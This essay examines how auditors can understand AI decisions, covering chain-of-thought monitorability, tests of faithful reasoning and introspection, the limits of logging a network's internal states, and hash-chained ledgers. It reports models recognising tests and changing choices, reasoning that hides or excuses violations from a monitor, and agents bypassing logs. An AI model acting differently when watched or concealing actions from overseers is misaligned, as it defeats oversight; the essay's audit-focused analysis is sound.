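Developers' reports suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative in some of the newest models. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) compare the system cards and safety reports that three companies published about new models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to ...". Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI also says that the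 set of tasks Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded", and the company's results suggest that the reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios.

Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, although it still considers the reasoning legible and informative.

Anthropic's reports are mixed. Its June 2026 system card describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as denser and harder to interpret, with more jargon. According to Davies and Bearman, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is slightly better able to control what appears in its chain of thought. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it to hide anything. Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

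Dense text is less of a problem than missing text. In a report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to the original reasoning. Such interpretations can introduce mistakes, but an auditor can check them against the original, which she can't do if the model never wrote the step down. This limit matters because Mythos 5.2, Lindsey reports, can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

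Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.2's internal states for signs that the model recognised tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because to show that recognising a test changed a choice, Anthropic would have to remove the recognition and see whether the choice changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

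If a model doesn't mention a test, that is also weak evidence that it didn't recognise one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised tests but didn't always write this down. According to Exame, six models in a November 2026 OpenAI study wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of OpenAI's coding agent. The text can therefore show that a model raised a suspicion, but not that it had none in other runs.

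A model's written reasoning can make violations harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Convincing excuses in the reasoning may account for the difference. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain it or give the number of records, so we shouldn't treat 51% as typical. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone didn't. To guard against being misled, an auditor could judge the actions alone before reading the model's reasons.

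### Whether hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning

One argument for relying on the chain of thought is that a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without it. A typical language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before producing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results in the text. If its answer depends on those results, the auditor can read at least part of how the model reached it.

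The argument is stronger for an agent that works for hours than for a loan decision. A model may be able to weigh an applicant's debt, late payments and time in the job without writing anything. The auditor can test this by running 100 applications twice, once with written reasoning and once without. If 98 of the verdicts are the same, the model didn't need its written reasoning for most of them, although it may still have used it.

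GPT-6 Astra can do more without written reasoning, which also weakens the argument, because a task that requires written reasoning in one model may not require it in the next. Press reports attribute this ability to a design that lets the model do more computation before it writes each token, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. They recommend giving qualified outsiders a model's raw chains of thought and details of its basic design, so that the outsiders can check whether the model still needs to write down its reasoning.

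Text that a model needs to write to reach its answer may still not faithfully describe how it got there. The model may need the computation it does while writing but not the meaning of the words, which Davies and Bearman call scaffolding. In an extreme case, a model could write a row of dots and still benefit from the extra steps. The wording may also carry information that an ordinary reader doesn't notice.

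The three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful require different tests:

| Problem | Test | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model justifies an answer it had already settled on | Add a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the hint |
| The words don't reflect the computation | Change or remove steps in the reasoning | The answer doesn't change as the steps imply |
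| The exact wording carries information | Reword the reasoning but keep its apparent meaning | Performance drops |

None of the tests detects all three problems. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from a full set, but found that no leading developer does.

### Whether models can report their internal states

Models do appear to have some information about themselves. Eftekharizadeh describes research showing that they are reasonably good at predicting whether they can answer a question. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than another, equally capable model predicts it. General knowledge about language models wouldn't give it this advantage, which suggests it has some information about itself that other models lack.

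Lindsey tested this more directly by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's internal states and asking the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Naming the concept isn't enough evidence alone, because adding the pattern for "ocean" also makes a model more likely to write about the ocean. The report is more convincing if the model says it notices something unusual before it mentions the concept.

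Singh and colleagues found that some earlier evidence of introspection disappeared under stricter controls, such as checking whether the input alone could produce the same report. A model that detects an added concept may still explain an earlier decision without using information about what caused it.

Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard for testing this last claim. Suppose a researcher changes an internal state linked to the hint, and the model's explanation shifts. The change might have shifted the explanation whatever the state represented. The researcher therefore has to repeat the intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the hint:

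specific effect = effect of changing the hint's internal state − effect of the matched control

Eftekharizadeh fixed the pass criteria before looking at the final test data. One of them requires good evidence that the control produces less than half of the original effect. Three methods produced promising results that didn't survive their controls:

| Method | Promising result | Result of the control |
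|---|---|---|
| Find the parts that matter most to the explanation | On one set of questions, the top parts had 2.42 times the effect of random parts | On another set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0 |
| Copy internal states from the decision into the explanation | The measured output shifted by 0.194 | States from a decision with a different hint shifted it by 0.189 |
| Find a direction that encodes the hint, then remove it | Llama-3.2-3B's explanation shifted measurably | A direction fitted to scrambled hint labels produced 61–76% of the shift |

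In the second row, almost all of the shift came from copying in other internal states, regardless of which hint they carried. In the third row, the direction predicted differences between hints very accurately, but removing it shifted the output by only 0.28% as much as changing the hint itself. A random direction with similar geometry had an even smaller effect, so a researcher who used only that control would have thought the result was specific to the hint.

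One result did pass, in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, where replacing the hint's direction with its value under a different hint had a larger effect than either control. But this replacement changed the internal states roughly three times as much as one control did and 12 times as much as the other, which could explain the result. The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of which answer the expert had named from the effect of whether the expert agreed with the model.

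These failures don't prove that models lack access to the causes of their decisions. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as "not established", because the information could travel by a route the tests missed. The tested models had at most about 8 billion weights, so larger ones may do better. I think Lindsey's and Binder's results make some access plausible, but they don't justify trusting a model's explanation of a particular decision.

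The auditor can still use the explanation as a suggestion about what to test. If the explanation gives late payments as the reason, she can remove them and rerun the decision. She also has to test facts the explanation doesn't mention, because it may have left out the one that mattered.

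## Why a complete record of internal states is not an explanation

An auditor who can't rely on what a model writes about its reasons might ask the bank to record everything that happens inside it. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Everything that turned the application into a refusal happened in the network's computation.
2. The bank can record that computation in full.
3. Therefore, the record contains the reason for the refusal.

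The first premise is true of the network, although it leaves out why training produced these weights and why the bank chose a cutoff of 0.50. The second is also true, although the record would be enormous. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a record can contain everything needed to work out an answer without containing the answer. A list of every purchase a shopper made last year is enough to work out her average weekly spending, but someone still has to add up the purchases and divide by 52. Everyone knows how to calculate an average, but nobody has a calculation that turns a network's internal states into the reason for its output.

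### What the numbers leave open

Suppose a second bank uses the same three-input network as the first, but with different weights on two of the inputs to A. The woman who was refused applies to both banks.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on debt in A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight on late payments in A | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| A, for the woman | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B, for the woman | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0.90, refused | 0.90, refused |
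| Score without her late payments | 0.71, refused | 0.48, approved |

A log of her inputs, the internal states and the score would be identical at both banks, yet clearing her late payments would get her a loan only from the second. Even a complete record of the states in a single run can't show what would have happened with different inputs. To find out, the auditor has to run an experiment, using the model's weights to score a version of the application without the late payments.

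She also has to choose which approved applicant to compare the woman with, since the log is the same whichever one she picks. And she has to explain the refusal in terms that mean something to the woman, because "B was 0.8" is true but wouldn't help anyone.

### A chip whose every state was known

A toy network may be too small to show what a complete record can reveal. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a larger system, the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and early video games. Many neuroscientists expected bigger recordings of brain activity to lead to an understanding of how brains compute. Nobody can check this on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Engineers understand the MOS 6502 completely, so Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it instead.

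Another team had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how each chip's 3,510 transistors were connected. A program that simulated the chip from this wiring diagram could run real games and output the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they could change any part of it and run it again.

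The researchers knew what a successful explanation of the chip would look like, because electrical engineering students learn one. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic unit takes them from small storage locations called registers, adds them and saves the result. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

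None of the methods led to this account:

- **Disabling parts.** The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 stopped only one game each, so a careless reader might conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". In fact, the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none of them is specialised for a game.
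- **Looking for what each part responds to.** The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. The researchers knew that the five examples they showed had no direct connection with that brightness.
- **Summarising all the activity.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them says little about how the chip processes information.
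- **Inferring influence from timing.** They tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. This correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.

The first of these results should worry an auditor most, because it shows that even an intervention, such as disabling a part, can produce true but useless facts if it targets the wrong units. Checking whether the game starts was also too broad a test, since starting a game involves many different operations. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. They would also have done better if they had known that processors contain adders and could look for them.

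### Whether the chip is a fair comparison

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the audience was split when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop before publication. Some people said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that the same chip can run any number of programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware".

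This objection has some force for AI too, because what a neural network has learned is in its weights. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that engineers deliberately make each level of a computer independent of the others, so a transistor need not correspond to anything in a game. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to improve the output, so the network's parts end up more closely related to what the input is about. The Texas features that researchers found and replaced in Claude fit this account. The chip example therefore probably makes the prospects for understanding neural networks look worse than they are. But the essay also says that no one can explain an LLM's output as precisely as we can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

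In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) suggests testing neuroscientists' methods on artificial networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does. Researchers also have all the data from an artificial network, so if they can't explain it, the problem must be in their methods or concepts. With a brain, they could blame a region they didn't record.

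Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people had a complete description of trained image classifiers and could inspect any state, yet couldn't say how one told a cat from a dog. Circuit tracing has since given partial answers to such questions, but Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a short and complete answer may not exist. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go that well. If a network's ability depends on a huge number of irregular facts about the world, any short account will leave out most of what makes it work.

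Lindsay is more hopeful and thinks it reasonable to expect some description of a network that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. An auditor who has to explain one refusal needs much less than a full account of the network, so her answer may be short even if the full account would be very long.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* warns that simulating a complete circuit doesn't necessarily show how it works. The paper takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge with a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. The researcher worked out the circuit's effective structure and found connection strengths that made it work as a ring attractor, roughly a loop of neurons in which the position of the active ones marks the direction. The idea of a ring attractor explained the circuit, but it had to come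 from outside the wiring data. Without such ideas, a complete map may explain little. Researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* quotes the verdict that the map "by itself has not explained anything".

### How large the log would be

A language model's internal states take up far more space than its text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. It has 80 layers, and each layer represents a token as a list of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes a number, keeping one list per layer takes

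80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.31 megabytes per token. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need 13 gigabytes. The same paper reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so the text of that transcript takes up only about 39 kilobytes. The states need more than 300,000 times as much space.

Even this log would be incomplete, because each layer computes other numbers on the way to its list.

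| Record of 10,000 tokens | Size |
|---|---|
| Text | 39 KB |
| One list of 8,192 numbers per layer | 13 GB |
| Activations of the 28,672 neurons in each layer | 46 GB |
| Attention weights, which set how much each token draws on itself and each earlier token, for 64 heads per layer | 512 GB |

The last figure grows with the square of the transcript's length, so a transcript twice as long needs four times the space. For the largest Llama 3 model, which has 126 layers of width 16,384, the figure in the second row rises to 41 GB.

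### Recomputing the states instead of storing them

Almost all of this storage is unnecessary if the auditor has a rerun record, because the weights, input, software and random seed determine the internal states. In the notation of information theory, H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y, and here it is zero:

H(states | weights, input, software, seed) = 0

So if a record contains everything needed to rerun a model, also storing the model's internal states adds no information. The same was true of the chip, since a wiring diagram and a game were enough to generate all 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

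For a language model, the auditor may not need the seed, because a full transcript lists every token the program drew. If she has all the tokens, including hidden reasoning, she can feed them back into the model and read the states from that run. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the states for eleven transcripts, at 13 gigabytes each, would take up more space than the model.

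Stored states are still worth having in three situations.

If the bank has replaced its network and nobody kept the old weights, the stored states are the only record of what the network computed. The auditor could still apply a probe trained on the same version of the network, or compare the woman's states with those of other applicants. But the auditor couldn't find out what the network would have done without the late payments, as the example of the two banks with identical logs shows.

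The rerun may be inexact. Small numerical differences between machines can change one token when two candidates are almost equally likely, and every later token may then differ. If the auditor feeds in the original text, the tokens can't change, but small differences in the states remain. If some of the original states were stored, she can measure how far her rerun departs from them. This check matters most for close decisions, where a tiny difference could turn "refuse" into "approve".

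The auditor may also lack access to the model's weights. A company that treats them as a trade secret might still hand over the states from one case. She could look for information in those states, but she couldn't change them and rerun the model, and she would have to take the company's word that they came from the right model. The company would help her more by running altered applications for her under conditions she could check.

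None of these situations requires a log of everything. In Llama 3 70B, the states at the single position where the model outputs "refuse" or "approve" take up 1.31 megabytes. They leave out the earlier tokens that the decision depended on, but a bank could afford to store them for every decision.

### Information that doesn't affect the output

An auditor may find information in a network's states that did not affect the decision. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example, adapted here to lending. A model always chooses the option with the higher score. It gives "approve" a score of 5 for everyone, and "refuse" a score of 1 for women and 0 for men. The auditor can tell each applicant's gender from the score for "refuse", but the model approves everyone because the score for "approve" is always higher.

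Language models are likely to carry such unused information because of how they are built. Each layer adds to a token's list of numbers instead of starting a new one, so much of what the early layers write remains readable later. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) argues that this makes probes attractive but also an unreliable guide to causes. The experiment examined how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise when the model has to infer it. Expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. There was no such delay when the conversation stated the partner's expertise outright. The layers where changes affected the output carried little readable information, so an auditor who fails to find gender in a layer hasn't shown that gender played no role there. The evidence comes from one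 model and 28 base conversations, and the paper calls it an initial demonstration.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny language models on a task where they knew exactly what a model needs to track. The task used nested brackets, such as "( { } )", with 20 to 40 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to know which of the brackets still open was opened last. A probe could also estimate the depth, meaning the number of brackets open at that point, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. But removing the direction that encoded depth didn't lower accuracy.

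The researchers then blocked only the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner. Accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. Depth may still matter, because other interventions suggested that it helps determine where the model directs its attention. The models had only two layers and one attention head each, and the task depends on finding one matching token. A loan decision combines many facts, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that in tasks of that kind, the gap between what can be read from a model's internal states and what affects its output could be smaller.

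The gap also appears in a model of ordinary design. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal states into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how strongly a truthfulness probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. They then removed different groups of features and counted how many answers changed.

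| Features removed | Answers changed in the main test | Answers changed on held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27%, depending on the number removed | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The held-out statements are the fairer test because the researchers hadn't used them to choose the features. On those statements, the difference between the first two groups is much smaller than one would expect from the headline figure of 27%. Removing the features that only the probe ranked highly still changed far more answers than removing random ones. A probe can therefore help an auditor decide where to look, but it can't identify which of its features produced the answer.

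What a probe can read is sometimes in the same place as what drives the output. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that changing one direction had its largest effect at layer 5, where a probe could also read that direction perfectly. But the probe results pointed to a broad region, from layer 0 to layer 15, and only the intervention distinguished layer 5 from the other layers in it.

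Eftekharizadeh describes the steps people tend to skip as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". A part of a network can contain some information and be important for the output, and disturbing that part can change what the model writes, even if the information itself has no influence. The part may matter because of something else it carries.

### Whether better tools would turn logs into explanations

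Someone who favours logging can accept all this and reply that the tools will improve. Police have solved old cases by running DNA tests on samples collected before such tests existed. Researchers in 2035 might similarly be able to explain a refusal from 2026 if someone has kept the evidence.

There is good reason to keep the log as evidence, but the log isn't an explanation. A blood sample doesn't identify anyone until a laboratory has a test and something to compare the result with. If an interpretability tool uses the log to find the reason for a refusal, the explanation comes from the tool. The tool can also be wrong, so an auditor with a complete log can still get a wrong explanation.

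Two auditors with the same log of a model's internal states could report different concepts. Sparse autoencoders have already given different teams different features for the same model, and *Methodological disaster zone* points out that this lack of uniqueness would be a problem even if the autoencoders lost no information.

A tool can even describe something that the model didn't do. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined transcoders, tools like the replacement features used in circuit tracing. If an example appears repeatedly in a transcoder's training data, the transcoder may memorise it even though the model did not, and the two outputs for that example can still match. An auditor who trusted the match would report that the model had recalled a memorised case when it had worked out the answer.

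To catch such a mistake, she has to intervene on the original model. She can't do this with stored states alone, so the hope for better tools is mainly a reason to preserve the model. A bank could also run today's best tool on every decision and log only its findings, which would take up little space. If researchers later found the tool misleading, those findings would lose their value. Someone would then have to repeat the analysis with the original weights and application, and would need to know that nobody had altered either.

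## What a tamper-evident ledger proves

A bank facing a lawsuit has a motive to alter an old application, the network's weights or related notes. A tamper-evident ledger lets others detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

### From one hash to a chain

A hash function turns any data, from one word to a file of weights, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. An auditor who has held the hash of the bank's weights since March can hash the file the bank gives her in November and see whether it is the same file.

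To protect a sequence of events, a program makes each entry's hash cover the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(entry(i) ‖ h(i−1))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. A ledger for the refused woman's application might look like this, with invented hashes of only four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
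|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application: debt 0.8, late payments 0.5, time in job 0.2 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Model version 3 returned a score of 0.90 | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Refused automatically, no human review | b402 | 51d9 |
| 4 | Refusal letter sent | 51d9 | e83a |

Suppose the applicant complains that no human looked at her file, and an employee changes entry 3 to "Refused after review by a loan officer". Rerunning the network wouldn't expose the lie, because the score would still be 0.90. But when the auditor hashes the new entry 3, the result is 0f6b, while the ledger lists 51d9. If the employee also replaces 51d9 with 0f6b, the auditor can still detect the change, because entry 4 contains 51d9 as the previous entry's hash.

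In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small program of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries at random. The program detected all 2,000 changes. As Nakrani says, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the test mainly shows that the program works as intended.

A more careful employee would recompute the hash of entry 4 and of every entry after it, which would make the chain consistent again, and nobody looking only at the ledger could tell. Nakrani acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage can do this. His program recorded 100,000 events at about 39 microseconds (millionths of a second) each, so rebuilding a chain of that length would take about four seconds. A chain that only the bank holds can therefore reveal accidental changes and clumsy edits, but it can't show whether the bank has rebuilt it.

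### A copy outside the bank

The solution is to give the latest hash to someone the bank doesn't control. The employee can still rewrite the ledger, but if the supervisory authority received e83a on the day of the refusal, the new version's final hash won't match it. The authority has to store only 32 bytes and doesn't need to see any customer's data.

Proving when a hash existed also helps. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A timestamping authority adds the time to a hash it receives and signs both, which shows that the ledger existed in that form by then. The bank can sign its own entries too, but that shows only that they came from someone with the bank's key, and the bank could also sign a second, altered version.

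With a plain chain, proving that one old record belongs to it means going through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, called the root. With four records:

left = H(h1 ‖ h2)

right = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(left ‖ right)

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the bank gives the auditor that record, h4 and "left". She computes h3, "right" and the root, then compares her root with the one an outsider holds. She never sees the other customers' records. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

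### What a blockchain adds and what it costs

A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers store and extend, following shared rules about which entries come next. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can read the entries, and no single operator can rewrite them. A bank could publish its roots there without depending on any one outsider to keep them.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare the options by what a person checking the record has to trust:

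| Where the latest hash is kept | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Only with the bank | The bank |
| In a signed message from the bank | The signing key |
| In a transparency log, a public list that only grows | The operator of the log |
| With a timestamping authority | The authority |
| On a public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running and its old entries stay fixed |

A public blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. Bindschaedler and colleagues give an example in which one company's agent passes a task to another company's agent, the result causes harm, and neither company trusts the other's log. The researchers say that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already accept an auditor. Loan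 disputes usually fall into this last category because the bank already answers to a supervisor, so a blockchain would add little.

The cost depends on how often the bank publishes a root, not on how many decisions each root covers. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation publishing each root took on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, this came to $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum. The two figures differ only because the assumed layer-2 fee was 3,000 times lower.

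By the same figures, Nubank could put a day's scores for 100 million customers in one Merkle tree and publish the root on Ethereum for about $7. A proof for one customer would need 27 hashes. But until it published the root, the bank could rewrite that day's entries without anyone noticing. Publishing more often would shorten this period but cost more.

Writing every decision to a public blockchain separately is far more expensive. Kulothungan (2025), in *Using Blockchain Ledgers to Record AI Decisions in IoT*, estimates about $3 per decision, which would cost Nubank $300 million a day. He therefore prefers a permissioned blockchain, which charges no fees and is run only by approved members. An auditor then has to ask who the members are, because if they all depend on the bank, they could agree to replace the ledger. Kulothungan suggests including independent auditors among the members.

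### What escapes detection

A ledger has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written. It is complete if it contains every event it should. An entry is true if it was correct when the bank wrote it. Hashes protect integrity, but a ledger with integrity can still be incomplete and contain false entries.

The bank's software could write "Refused after review by a loan officer" in every refusal from the start, whether or not an officer had reviewed the file. The hashes would show only that the entry had not been changed since. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, makes the same point about signatures: someone with a valid key can sign a false report. The auditor therefore has to compare the entry with other evidence. For example, if the ledger shows one officer reviewing 400 files in ten minutes, she has good reason to doubt that he read them.

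An agent might delete a file through a route that bypasses the logging program, so the deletion is never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they don't try to guarantee a complete log. Their system can detect that a whole batch is missing, but not that an event never entered a batch. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unlogged event leaves no gap in the numbers.

One partial solution is to give people receipts. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a program that returns a signed receipt for each decision it records. Someone who has kept a receipt can demand the matching entry. The woman's refusal letter could serve the same purpose if the ledger contained no record of her application. But this works only for events that someone outside the bank knows about.

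Another safeguard is to run the logging program on hardware that can certify which software is running, so that outsiders can check that nobody has modified the program. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work and expect it to make bypassing the log harder but not impossible.

**Deleting the last entry.** If someone deletes entry 4, the last entry in the woman's ledger, entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain ending in 51d9, because no earlier entry refers to entry 4. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, a plain hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events but missed them at the last entry. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) reports the same weakness in the audit log of its filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen.

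This matters most just after an incident, when the entries that describe it are the newest. If the bank sends its latest hash to the authority at midnight, and an employee deletes the morning's entries at noon, the authority can't use its copy to detect the deletion, because the copy covers only what the ledger contained at midnight.

The bank could also show one version of the ledger to the auditor and another to the woman's lawyer. Each version would pass every check on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of them, but comparing the forks with the published roots revealed all ten. So if different outsiders hold the hashes, they have to compare them with one another. Abak adds that a dishonest outsider could sign two conflicting hashes.

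| What happens | Chain held only by the bank | Latest hash also held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old entry | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits it and recomputes all later hashes | Missed | Detected |
| Someone deletes the newest entries | Missed | Detected if an outsider's hash covers them |
| The bank writes a false entry | Missed | Missed |
| The bank never logs an event | Missed | Missed |

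### Designs from 2026

Four designs published in 2026 show how fast such ledgers run. Three were each written by one independent researcher, and none has results from everyday use at a bank. They ran on different machines and recorded different things, so their speeds aren't directly comparable.

| Design | Authors | Measured cost per event | A limit the authors state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | One | 22.4 microseconds | Whoever controls the storage can rebuild the chain |
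| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | One | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds if it waits for the disk | It doesn't prove that a model ran |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Three, at two research institutions | 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes | It doesn't record what happens inside the model |
| AIREP | One | Not measured | A valid signature doesn't make a report true |

Speed is rarely a problem. Even the 16 milliseconds in the second row would go unnoticed in a loan decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that their system adds about 48 microseconds per event, but that is the total logging time. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds in the same test, so the system adds about 27.

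Beshane's program, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, can wait until the computer confirms that an entry is on disk, and its receipt records whether it did. A computer normally holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk, and a crash in that moment erases it. If an agent runs a command that crashes the machine, the lost entry may be the one that explains the crash. Waiting cut the program's capacity from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. Nubank would need more than 1,100 a second to score 100 million customers in a day, so if it waited for confirmation, it would have to write entries in groups or use several machines.

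Beshane also reports that the software released with his earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI didn't reproduce the performance the paper claimed. He removed a part that was supposed to provide cryptographic proofs and rebuilt the rest. An auditor should therefore test a ledger product before relying on its description.

A ledger's contents may matter more than how it protects them. Agent Flight Recorder has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the safety rules the system checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Other fields identify the documents the agent had retrieved, the software versions and any other agent that had requested the task. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the entry where a safety rule had checked a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while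 a search by field returned only the correct entry. This advantage comes from how the log is organised and would exist without hashes. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the searches themselves, so real investigations may not go as smoothly.

Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this reasoning varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out makes the ledger easier to share, but investigators lose one of their main sources of hypotheses about why an agent chose a command.

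AIREP, Abak's design, keeps separate records of a decision, the instruction to carry it out, the action and the observed effect. A record that the bank's system decided to send a refusal letter doesn't prove that the mailing program received the instruction, that it sent the letter or that the letter arrived. If a record is missing, AIREP reports the gap and doesn't assume that the step failed or succeeded. An outside developer wrote a program to check AIREP records, and it gave the expected result in 17 of 18 test cases. The developer had access to the expected results, so this is weaker evidence than a blind test would be.

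### Claims that a ledger explains decisions

Some supporters of ledgers promise more than an unaltered record. The credit-scoring company FICO patented a blockchain for developing AI models, and its article *How to Use Blockchain to Build Responsible AI* presents it as a way to get models with "more explainability, less bias and fewer hallucinations". The article, written by the patent's principal inventor, gives no measurements for these claims.

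FICO's ledger records how people build a model. It lists the requirements, the training and test data, the variables, who worked on each part, which tests they ran and which manager approved the result. FICO says it releases a model only after the ledger shows every step as complete. If a variable turns out to be faulty, the company can look up every model that uses it.

Such a record could show who decided to include late payments among the inputs and which tests convinced the bank to rely on the network. But it doesn't show why the network gave this woman a score of 0.90. The ledger can require someone to mark a bias test as complete, but that mark doesn't show whether the test was any good.

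Kulothungan wants to record individual decisions as well. Each entry would contain the device and model that produced the decision, the output, the time and a hash of the input. In his example, a sensor on a farm measures soil moisture of 10%, and the system opens a water valve. When the farmer asks why, he can use the ledger to find the stored measurement and the model, which has a threshold of 15%. The valve opened because the soil moisture was below that threshold.

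The example works because the model is a rule that anyone can read. If the bank's network replaced the rule, the auditor could use the same ledger to find the application, the weights and the score, but not the reason for the refusal.

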